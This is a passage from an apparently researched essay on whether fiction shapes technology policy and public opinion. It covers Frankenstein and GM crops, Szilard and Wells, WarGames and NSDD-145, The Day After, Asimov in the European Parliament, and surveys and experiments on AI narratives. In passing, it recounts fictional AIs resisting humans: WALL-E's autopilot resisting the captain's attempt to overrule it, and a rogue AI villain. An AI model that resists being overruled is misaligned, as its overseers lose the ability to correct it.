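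The torches, the castle and the "baron" whom Lewis names as the monster's maker all come from the films. In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein is a student who runs away from his creature on the night it comes to life because he can't bear the sight of it. The creature learns to speak by secretly watching a family. It starts killing only after everyone it approaches has driven it away, and it tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend."

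The popular reading has some support in the text. *Frankenstein; or, the modern Prometheus*, an article on using the novel to teach health science students, quotes Victor's warning about "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". But Victor has an obvious motive for blaming knowledge instead of his own conduct, and as he dies he says that someone else may yet succeed. Readers who think he should never have made the creature will probably want to ban the technology, while those who think he should have looked after it will want companies to monitor what they release. Lewis was complaining that a regulator had declined to examine each new crop, which is fairly close to Shelley's theme of neglect, but this point got lost once other people took up his slogan.

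People who use the name Frankenstein don't agree about the technology. In interviews reported in *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?*, one interviewee, Gina, objected to genetically modified crops because "it's like Frankenstein", while another, Dwayne, used the name to mock people who feared them. Engineers design gene drives to spread a genetic change through a wild population. Experts interviewed for *Gene drive communication* remembered headlines about a "Franken-mosquito", but one thought "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a much better fit, since the apprentice starts a process he can't stop.

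European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years from the late 1990s. British newspapers were printing stories about "Frankenstein food" at the time, but mad cow disease had recently given Europeans a good reason to distrust official assurances about food. The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger has criticised blaming such worries on science fiction, because it lets officials dismiss them.

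The Frankenstein comparison is easier to connect with a decision in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory there for recombinant DNA research, in which biologists combine genes from different organisms. *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of the dispute and its oral histories, traces the comparison to Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who clashed with Harvard's biologists in public. The city council imposed a moratorium and asked a panel of residents to investigate. After months of evidence, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra precautions. But the council had enough reason to act without the comparison, because biologists had raised the alarm themselves. Leading researchers had called for a pause in some of these experiments in 1974, and several Harvard scientists opposed the laboratory.

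### Wells's bombs and Szilard's patent

H. G. Wells wrote *The World Set Free* in 1913. In the novel, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, and atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war in 1956. Wells took much of the science from a book about radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and he dedicated the novel to that book.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read it in Berlin in 1932 and, by his own account, regarded it as fiction and nothing more. The next year he fled to London, where he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed large-scale atomic power as moonshine. Szilard recalled that he was crossing a street when he thought of a way to get it. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and so on. The number of splits doubles at each step,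 so the 80th doubling gives

2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

That is nearly half the atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Each step takes a tiny fraction of a second, so such a reaction could power a city or destroy one.

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, then assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. A novel seems to have changed his decision, but the patent, which stayed secret until 1949, would have given a weapons designer nothing of practical use. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein shows that it described no bomb and hardly even a reactor. Szilard didn't know which element would work. In his main example, each reaction set off only one more, so the number never doubled, and the process relied on particles made of two neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed.

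The novel may have mattered more in January 1939, when Szilard heard that German chemists had split uranium. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled that Wells's predictions "appeared suddenly real to me". He wanted physicists in the United States, Britain and France to keep any further results from the Germans. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

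Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions. Reading Wells may have helped Szilard picture the consequences, which might explain why he took the 10% so seriously. But he had also seen how quickly the Nazis took over Germany, and he might well have been just as cautious without reading the book.

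Szilard lost the argument against publishing when a French team published its results in March and the head of physics at Columbia University decided that the Americans should publish too. That summer Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about uranium, and in October he learned that Roosevelt had appointed a committee. By then the physicists Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller were also pressing the government to act, mainly because they feared a German bomb. In 1940, scientists in Britain separately worked out that a bomb was feasible. The nuclear age would almost certainly have begun without *The World Set Free*.

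Szilard gave most of this account decades later, when he knew how events had turned out, but there is some evidence from the time. In March 1934 he sent the novel's first chapter to the industrialist Hugo Hirst and commented that writers might prove better forecasters of atomic power than scientists.

### Two films about the end of the world

Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) follows people in Melbourne waiting for radioactive dust to reach them after a nuclear war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere. Stanley Kramer's film version opened in 1959. Eisenhower administration officials worried that it would make audiences give up on civil defence, so they discussed it in cabinet and prepared guidance on how to respond. Their reaction is documented, but they were trying to protect existing policy.

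*When can Fiction Change the World?*, an essay by a novelist who wanted to write usefully about AI, credits films about nuclear apocalypse with increasing support for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The films may have helped, but the essay offers no evidence. Fallout from an American test had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, scientists were finding radioactive strontium in children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis came less than a year before the treaty. These events would make it very hard to isolate the contribution of Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*.

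The case of *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, is much better documented. The film shows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. President Reagan watched a tape at Camp David almost six weeks before the broadcast. In his diary entry for 10 October 1983, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan did give a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. But later in the same diary entry, Reagan concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". This is less helpful to Craig's case because it was already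 Reagan's policy.

Reagan wrote about the film again in his diary on 18 November. He called it propaganda against nuclear weapons and said his administration would use it to show why it should carry on as before. Gizmodo concludes from the diary that he thought the film vindicated his tough approach. The first new American missiles reached West Germany within days of the broadcast, and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in protest.

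The later change also has several other possible explanations. In September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. In November, a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet commanders, as Reagan's advisers later learned. On the day of the second diary entry, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed Reagan on the real plans for nuclear war, which he found sobering. The film may have contributed too, but nobody can tell how much, and Reagan himself wrote that it confirmed his existing view.

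The effect on the public was easier to measure. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast to more than 80 million viewers, some before it aired and some after. The survey found little sign of the shift in opinion on the arms race that many commentators had expected. Because the calls were only hours apart, other news was unlikely to have affected the comparison, but viewers also had little time to think about the film.

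In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and surveyed the same people again afterwards. They asked how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. They concluded that reports of opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's impact. The polls and the survey don't really conflict, since someone can think about a danger more often without changing their mind about missiles.

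A survey like this needs a comparison group of people who didn't watch the film, because everybody heard the same news that fortnight. Suppose the share who often thought about nuclear war rose from 30% to 42% among viewers and from 28% to 35% among everyone else. The film's apparent effect would be the difference between the two increases, (42 − 30) − (35 − 28) = 5 percentage points, rather than the full 12-point rise among viewers. Even this estimate could be wrong, because viewers chose to watch and the others couldn't avoid the publicity. Laboratory studies of persuasion can avoid both problems by choosing at random who sees the film.

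The public mood had also started to change before the broadcast. Powell's master's thesis reports surveys in which Americans' expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982. ABC therefore showed the film to people who were already very worried, or recently had been.

### WarGames

In John Badham's *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, whether this was possible. Ware told them that people at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks, left their systems open so that they could work from home at weekends. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston says that Ware had been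 warning the Defense Department about this for years without success.

The warning reached President Reagan through the film. Lasker's parents had been friends of the Reagans, and he telephoned the First Lady's office to arrange a screening. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June. Four days later, at a White House meeting, he described the plot to officials and members of Congress, who tried not to smirk, and asked General Vessey whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

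The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose book *Dark Territory* is the main source for this exchange, links it to a directive that Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), known as NSDD-145, set up a committee to protect government computers and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the "national manager" for computer security. The director could examine government systems and approve their security standards, including those for systems that held sensitive but unclassified information.

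A declassified 1983 draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security*, written by the NSA, complicates this history. In a cover sheet dated 7 September 1983, the CIA described the draft as a revision of a Carter administration directive on protecting telecommunications. A small working group had first met on 29 August, less than three months after Reagan's question. The documents don't mention the film, but the CIA noted that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the old policy, and Reagan had asked about computer break-ins. The government would probably have updated its rules on telephone lines anyway, but the film may be part of the reason the new rules covered computers so soon.

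Pressure also came from other directions. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. A House subcommittee published a report on computer security in April 1984. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that the directive largely matched the subcommittee's recommendations.

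According to Bankston, legislators also watched clips of *WarGames* in hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, which Congress passed in 1984 as part of a larger crime bill. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) credits the film with helping to produce those laws. That seems fair, although Congress would probably have legislated within a few years anyway, because real teenagers were breaking into laboratory computers.

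The NSA's new role didn't last. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to giving a spy agency authority over civilian computers, and Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act moved responsibility for unclassified federal systems to the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, and left the NSA to protect military and intelligence systems. The president signed a revised version of the directive in July 1990 (National Security Council, 1992).

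Other parts of the directive survived. Its committee appears to have formed, although MEL Magazine reports that it never did. The Systems Security Steering Group, the senior group above the committee, issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government* (1986), and the committee still exists under another name.

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, doubts that films changed the president's mind about nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, because he had formed those opinions long before. Weinberg is probably right, but the case for the film's influence rests on computer break-ins, about which Reagan had no settled opinion. The film prompted him to ask a question about them to someone who could find out the answer.

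### Asimov in Parliament and Tom Cruise at Camp David

Stories about AI have appeared in official documents and in accounts of how officials wrote them. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted in February 2017, asked the European Commission to propose a law on damage caused by robots. Its opening clause mentions Frankenstein's monster, the Greek myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robots. A later clause applies Asimov's laws to the designers, producers and operators of robots, on the ground that the laws cannot be converted into machine code. The resolution also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

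The Parliament had already received expert advice against much of this. *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study commissioned by its legal affairs committee, pointed out that Asimov kept his laws vague to make the plots more interesting and wrote them for robots, not people. Nevejans, a French law scholar, thought that supporters of robot personhood had taken "a fanciful vision of the robot" from science fiction. She recommended insurance and a compensation fund as better ways to pay victims.

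Her study quotes the draft, which applied Asimov's laws to designers "until such time, if ever," as robots became self-aware, and gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". In the final text, the Parliament kept Asimov's laws but dropped the references to self-awareness and rights, and postponed electronic persons to "the long run". The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and the Parliament itself rejected the idea in 2020.

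Fiction may have helped to put robot personhood on the agenda, but lawyers already had a more direct precedent in companies, which are legal persons. The idea led to no lasting decision. The citation of Frankenstein is even weaker evidence of fiction's influence, because it shows only that whoever drafted the clause wanted the opening to sound cultured.

As President Biden prepared to sign an executive order on AI in October 2023, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that even if Biden had not been worried about AI beforehand, the film gave him "plenty more to worry about".

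Reed allowed that Biden was already concerned, but two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" him to sign the order. Boak and O'Brien describe months of preparation, with discussions at two cabinet meetings and two meetings of the president's science advisers. Biden had also met civil society groups about AI in San Francisco in June, before the film was released.

The order's contents don't suggest that the film influenced it either. Boak and O'Brien attribute the order's emphasis on labelling AI-generated material to Biden's worry about false images and sounds. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. The requirement that developers share safety test results with the government is closer to the film's subject, but it built on promises companies had already made. President Trump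 revoked the order in January 2025.

### Ranking the cases

The table puts the cases in order of the strength of the evidence:

| Work | Did the decision-maker know it? | Reaction on record? | Did a decision change? | Did it last? | Unlikely without the story? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Yes | Yes, within four days | Yes, an inquiry and probably the directive's scope | Partly | Perhaps, at least so soon |
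| *The World Set Free* | Yes | Yes, from 1934 | Yes, a secret patent | Until 1949 | Perhaps |
| *The Day After* | Yes | Yes, the same day | Not clearly | Unclear | No good evidence |
| *Frankenstein*, in Cambridge | The story, if not the book | Yes | Yes, a moratorium | For months | Probably not |
| *Mission: Impossible* | Yes | Through an aide | Not clearly | Revoked in 2025 | Probably not |
| Asimov and others, in the European Parliament | Apparently | Yes, in the resolution | No | No | Unclear |
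| *On the Beach* | Yes | Yes, from officials | No clear case | No | No good evidence |

*WarGames* comes first because several people witnessed Reagan's question and the answer led to work inside the government. Szilard's case depends more on his own testimony, and the patent he kept secret was harmless. His later campaign mattered far more, but the novel was only a small part of what caused it.

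Both stories drew on a specialist's knowledge, Soddy's for one and Ware's for the other. Each also reached someone who could check it. Szilard could do the physics, and Reagan could ask a general. The stories didn't have to serve as evidence, because they prompted both men to look for it. Reagan saw *The Day After* in the same year, but he had held firm opinions on its subject for decades.

### Stories that left no trace

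The seven cases are a poor sample because all of them are famous. The Reagans watched more than 350 films at Camp David, and historians discuss perhaps two or three of them as influences on policy. Many of the others were comedies and westerns, but a scientist who advises a film studio in the hope of warning a president is still unlikely to succeed.

Coincidence alone will also produce some convincing anecdotes. If writers publish 1,000 stories about dangerous machines in a decade, and one in a hundred comes out shortly before a related law, a historian will find ten apparent successes even if no legislator read any of the stories. The people best placed to tell these anecdotes often benefit from them, as when a screenwriter wants credit for changing history or an aide wants the president to seem thoughtful.

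The doubts then disappear as the story is repeated. *When can Fiction Change the World?* states as fact that Reagan became more opposed to nuclear weapons after watching *The Day After*. It suggests that the film succeeded because Republicans didn't have to treat it as a partisan attack, although Reagan had privately called it propaganda. To its credit, the essay also includes disappointing cases. In *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), a story about a German invasion of Britain, George Chesney argued for stronger defences, which the Liberal government of the day disliked. Both parties supported such spending twenty years later, but by then there were many other reasons for it.

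David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "the WarGames effect" for scientists' attempts to use films to frighten the public into supporting a cause. He told MEL Magazine that advisers on the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) hoped to stop people laughing at the danger, and he thinks they succeeded. The films may have helped, but people may also have taken the danger more seriously because astronomers had watched a comet crash into Jupiter in 1994.

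Stories that influenced a decision for the worse are harder to find in such collections. New America suggests the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, which critics called "Star Wars". A council led by the science fiction writers Jerry Pournelle and Larry Niven had promoted the idea, and Reagan borrowed some of its language in the speech announcing the plan in March 1983. The government spent billions of dollars and got very little missile defence in return. Science fiction writers were divided on the plan, with Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke among its critics. Reagan also listened to Edward Teller and some military advisers who favoured missile defence.

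The records could also be missing real successes. An official who drops a bad plan after reading a novel has no reason to tell anyone, and may not know that the novel was the cause.

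## Surveys, interviews and content analysis: which stories about AI circulate

Researchers have catalogued stories about AI, surveyed the public and interviewed people who build AI systems to find out which stories most people come across. Many of these researchers worked with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, so the main studies share a vocabulary and probably some blind spots.

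### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted people's hopes for intelligent machines into four categories that build on one another. People hope AI will give them much longer lives (*immortality*). They want to spend those lives free of work (*ease*) and fill the free time with pleasure and company (*gratification*). They then want enough power over others to protect all this (*dominance*).

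Each hope has a matching fear. Someone who keeps extending their life may become more machine than human (*inhumanity*), and someone freed from work may find that nobody needs them (*obsolescence*). People with perfect artificial friends may lose interest in each other (*alienation*), and people who gain power through machines may see the machines turn on them (*uprising*). Cave and Dihal think control links each hope to its fear. In the film *WALL-E*, for example, machines do everything for the passengers of a spaceship, and this looks like ease until the autopilot resists the captain's attempt to overrule it.

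Cave and Dihal's scheme classifies stories but doesn't measure their audiences, so a widely seen film and a forgotten magazine story can each illustrate a category. They describe it as an account of English-language Western stories, so it may not fit other traditions.

### Bodies, extremes and missing narrators

In 2017 and 2018 the centre and the Royal Society held four workshops with more than 150 people from AI research, literary studies, journalism, government and business. The resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (Royal Society, 2018), also concentrates on the English-speaking West, especially Britain.

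One of its main findings is that fictional AI usually has a humanlike body. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they tend to picture any other intelligence in human form, as they did with gods and angels. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, and so give them the shape of the workers they replace. Film-makers also need parts for actors. The bodies are often exaggerated, either muscular and male like the Terminator's or conventionally beautiful and female like Ava's in *Ex Machina*. Japanese writers give their machines bodies too, but often make them friends. The best-known example is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

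The stories also tend towards extremes. Writers need conflict, and a perfect society offers very little, so a frightening future is easier to make exciting than a pleasant one. At one workshop, Gabriel Recchia presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

The workshops' third concern was who tells the stories. Women and people of colour have had less access to training, money and influential platforms, and they appear less often as protagonists. Film studios make this worse by financing films that resemble earlier successes. The director Lana Wachowski complained that "originality cannot be economically modelled". The *Terminator* series, for example, was approaching its sixth film when the report came out.

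Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asked 25 academics which stories about AI were missing. The academics wanted fewer stories about AI as a cure-all or robots taking over, and more about ordinary uses such as cooking, gardening, care for the elderly and tracking bird migration. Chubb and colleagues describe this as a study of what experts believe about stories, and the same caution applies to the workshops. People who study misleading stories for a living may well overestimate how common those stories are.

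Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, examined news coverage from March to October 2020 and found that it presented AI as a source of social progress (55%) more often than as a Pandora's box of uncontrollable dangers (33%). The articles were more positive than newspapers' pictures of the Terminator might suggest.

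### What the British public had heard

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested whether people in the UK knew the eight hopes and fears. They surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel that a market research company ran for the BBC and weighted the answers to match the population.

They first asked whether people had heard of AI, and 85% had. Then they asked how people would describe AI to a friend, and 622 answered. Of these answers, 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Some people gave no explanation, and 36 answers only expressed alarm, such as "scary" or "creepy".

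After giving everyone a definition of AI, the researchers showed them one sentence for each hope or fear, in random order. The table gives the percentage who had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, and the percentages who chose the top or bottom three points on two ten-point scales:

| Idea | Heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55 | 8 | 51 | 35 | 12 |
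| Ease | 53 | 29 | 13 | 48 | 5 |
| Uprising | 44 | 7 | 45 | 30 | 16 |
| Dominance | 30 | 17 | 34 | 42 | 7 |
| Alienation | 20 | 8 | 51 | 18 | 25 |
| Immortality | 19 | 25 | 21 | 19 | 28 |
| Gratification | 16 | 11 | 30 | 18 | 26 |
| Inhumanity | 13 | 8 | 38 | 12 | 30 |

Only the sentences for ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Even the one for gratification, which promised a "perfect friend" who is always there to listen, worried almost three times as many people as it excited. This supports Cave and Dihal's view that people can see something to fear in a hopeful story about AI.

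The exact wording matters when reading these figures. The survey described uprising as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention a revolt. Someone who thought computers would soon outperform people at most jobs could call that likely without expecting a war, so the survey doesn't show that 30% of the British public expected machines to revolt. The sentence for obsolescence mentioned machines replacing people in relationships as well as in jobs, which Cave and colleagues admit blurred the line between obsolescence and alienation.

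The ideas that people, as a group, considered more probable were also better known. Across the eight rows of the table, the correlation between the "heard of it" and "likely" columns is about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Hearing a story may make people believe it, but journalists also write more about developments that already look probable, and that alone could produce the same correlation. The figures compare eight ideas rather than individual people, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

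The survey gives even less evidence about fiction, because the phrase "the media or in conversation" covers news and everyday talk as well as films. Only 14 people mentioned fiction when they described AI, and every work they named was a film or television series. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* had the most mentions, with six, probably in part because of its title.

Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. More men than women had heard of the uprising idea (48% against 39%), and Cave and colleagues suggest this is because writers and studios have mostly aimed science fiction at boys. People with lower incomes and less education were also less likely to have heard of it, which surprised the researchers because British tabloids often illustrate articles on AI with the Terminator.

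About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Others cited their age, the power of companies or a belief that nobody can stop technology.

### Opinion in 2026

The British government's *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings*, published in January 2026, reports that 97% of 1,189 adults had heard of AI, although only 17% said they could explain it in detail.

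The British have become warier of AI as it has become more familiar. Ipsos' *The British reserve* found that 38% thought in 2026 that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, down from 46% in 2023. In surveys for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the share worried about AI deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59% in a later round. In the United States, Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans used AI for research, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

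None of these questions concerns what people have read or watched, so the answers don't measure any influence of fiction. The subjects hint slightly that some worries come from elsewhere. Very few Hollywood films are about welfare eligibility, so people who worry about it have more likely been following the news or dealing with a benefits office.

A few surveys ask about science fiction. In a 2020 University of Delaware survey that Paul Brewer worked on, keen viewers of the genre were more favourable to developing AI than people who didn't watch it, even though AI often behaves badly on screen. The films may have made viewers more favourable, but people who already like technology are also more likely to watch films about it.

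Brewer and colleagues made some progress on this by questioning the same Americans twice, as Schofield and Pavelchak had done for *The Day After*. Following technology news predicted a change in support for AI. Watching science fiction predicted a change only in combination with other habits, such as how much technology news people followed. Even so, science fiction fans might have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to films.

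### Films as shorthand

Interviews can show how people use the stories they recognise in surveys. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or engineering, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had become popular. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

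The 60 students in Vicsek and Pinter's study found bad futures easy to imagine. They described burning cities and robot dictatorships, and about a third used a film as shorthand. When asked for a negative future, one just answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, mentioning better healthcare, better schools and more security. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of positive stories to borrow from. Only 15 of the students said they liked science fiction, so its plots had evidently spread well beyond its fans.

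The students rarely treated the films as forecasts and were more likely to think that a milder version of the problem could happen. Jenny Kitzinger found roughly the same thing in earlier British research on biotechnology, in which people used films to illustrate a point while knowing that they were fiction. This use of fiction is more sophisticated than Yudkowsky's complaint about the *Terminator* films suggests, although a milder version of an unlikely plot can still be unlikely.

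The gap is convincing, but its cause is less clear. Science fiction may be responsible, or disasters may simply be easier to describe than contentment, which was the conclusion reached about writers at the Royal Society's workshops. If the second explanation is right, students would struggle with utopias even in a country with no science fiction. Interviewing people about the future of something without famous films, such as pensions, would help separate the two explanations.

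### What AI researchers read

Stories could affect AI more directly through the people who build it. For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. They identified six roles that literature played in the field, which partly overlap with the four functions of stories in *Storylistening*.

*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of literature affecting people's research and career choices. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made one team working on networks want a cooler interface, although it didn't give them their ideas. A researcher on software that responds to emotion said Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Asimov's robot stories had made one interviewee want to become a real-life Susan Calvin, his fictional robot psychologist.

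Stories also helped researchers form a community. One large AI centre had named two communal areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon worries that a shared reading list can exclude people as well as bring them together, particularly if white British and American men wrote most of it. Researchers also used well-known stories when explaining their work to the public, often to say it was nothing like *The Terminator*.

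The interviewees' choices for ethical thinking were less predictable. One mentioned Andrei Tarkovsky's films and another *Madame Bovary*. The last role was imagining the societies that AI might lead to. Banks's Culture novels were an obvious source, but one interviewee also suggested the Bloomsbury group, the circle of writers and artists around Virginia Woolf, as a model for life without jobs.

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call the study a pilot, and its size suits it to finding roles better than to measuring them. Suppose one AI researcher in ten chose their career because of a novel. The chance that a random sample of twenty includes at least one of them is

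1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Twenty interviews would probably be enough to discover that this happens, but not to show how often. If five of the twenty mentioned it, the true share among all researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. That range assumes a random sample, and people who agree to talk about their favourite books probably read more than their colleagues.

The interviewees were also explaining their own pasts, and may have misjudged what influenced them. A roboticist who loved Asimov at twelve, for example, may credit him with a decision that owed more to a good physics teacher. Dillon is sceptical of the grander anecdotes about fiction's influence. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, although people often say he invented it in a story.

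The Royal Society report, which drew on this then unpublished research, described the influence of science fiction on the field as "significant and distributed". Twenty interviews are much better evidence that the influence is distributed than that it is significant. The report recommended a large survey of AI researchers to check the claim, and in 2022 Dillon was still calling for further research of this kind.

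### Imaginaries in policy

Researchers who study government often look beyond single stories to sociotechnical imaginaries, which the legal and science studies scholar Sheila Jasanoff defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Under this definition, many people have to share a vision, institutions have to build it into things like budgets and laws, and someone has to keep presenting it in public. Nuclear power was one such vision in the 1950s, when Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter" and governments invested heavily in reactors.

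In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev apply the idea to AI risk. They compare three groups and analyse one text from each:

- For people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, they use *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence.
- For accelerationists, who want faster progress and less regulation, they use *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen.
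- For critics of AI's present harms, such as surveillance and discrimination, they use the research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants affected communities to help direct research and to be able to refuse harmful systems.

Oldenburg and Papyshev ask of each text what future it describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science and technology play, and how much people can still change. The answers differ a great deal, but they argue that all three texts treat the future as fixed unless society adopts the author's own remedy. They think this narrows the range of policies that governments consider, and they see signs of it in existing rules. President Biden's order on AI, for instance, determined which developers had to report to the government by the amount of computation used to train a model, which they interpret as assuming that more computation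 means more danger.

The comparison is useful, but the charge of determinism would apply to any warning. MIRI warns of disaster unless governments act, and DAIR warns that injustice will continue unless communities resist. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will kill them without antibiotics isn't a fatalist, and the advice is bad only if other treatments would work.

The evidence that these stories narrow policy is thin as well. One text can't represent a whole movement. MIRI also published its text after Biden signed the order, so the text can't have influenced the order, although the ideas in it are older. Officials may also have chosen computation because they can measure it before anyone tests the model. Some of the paper's own examples suggest that several stories can coexist in policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Britain's AI Security Institute as working on both catastrophic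 risks and present harms. They also cite an analysis of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, in which Bakiner found several conflicting imaginaries.

Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing them. As with the Budapest students and the British AI researchers, interviews could show which stories officials know and how they talk about them, but not how the stories affect them, because officials, like everyone else in these studies, had already chosen what to read and watch. To measure those effects, researchers have to assign the stories themselves, preferably at random.

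## Experiments on readers and viewers

Psychologists test how a story affects people by giving it to a randomly chosen group and giving the rest something else or nothing. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the story. Most of these experiments use stories about illness, crime or prejudice, and only a few use stories about robots or AI.

### How a story might persuade

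*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) offers the most influential explanation. It defines *transportation* as absorption in a story, with the reader's attention, feelings and mental images focused on it. Green and Brock measured this with a questionnaire scored from 15 to 105. To check that the scale worked, they gave some students "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. Others read a version in which a clown blowing bubbles makes her giggle. The average score was 74 for the original and 62 for the altered version.

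In the first main experiment, 97 students read the murder story. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the less absorbed half did. They also seemed more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients, though that difference was less certain. Whether students believed they were reading a newspaper report or a short story made almost no difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed afterwards.

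Students who already feared crime might have found the story more absorbing, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, Green and Brock asked 50 students for their opinions several weeks before the students read the story, and these opinions didn't predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 people, Green and Brock told some readers to look out for words a fourth-grader wouldn't understand. This made those readers less absorbed, and they also agreed less with what the story implied.

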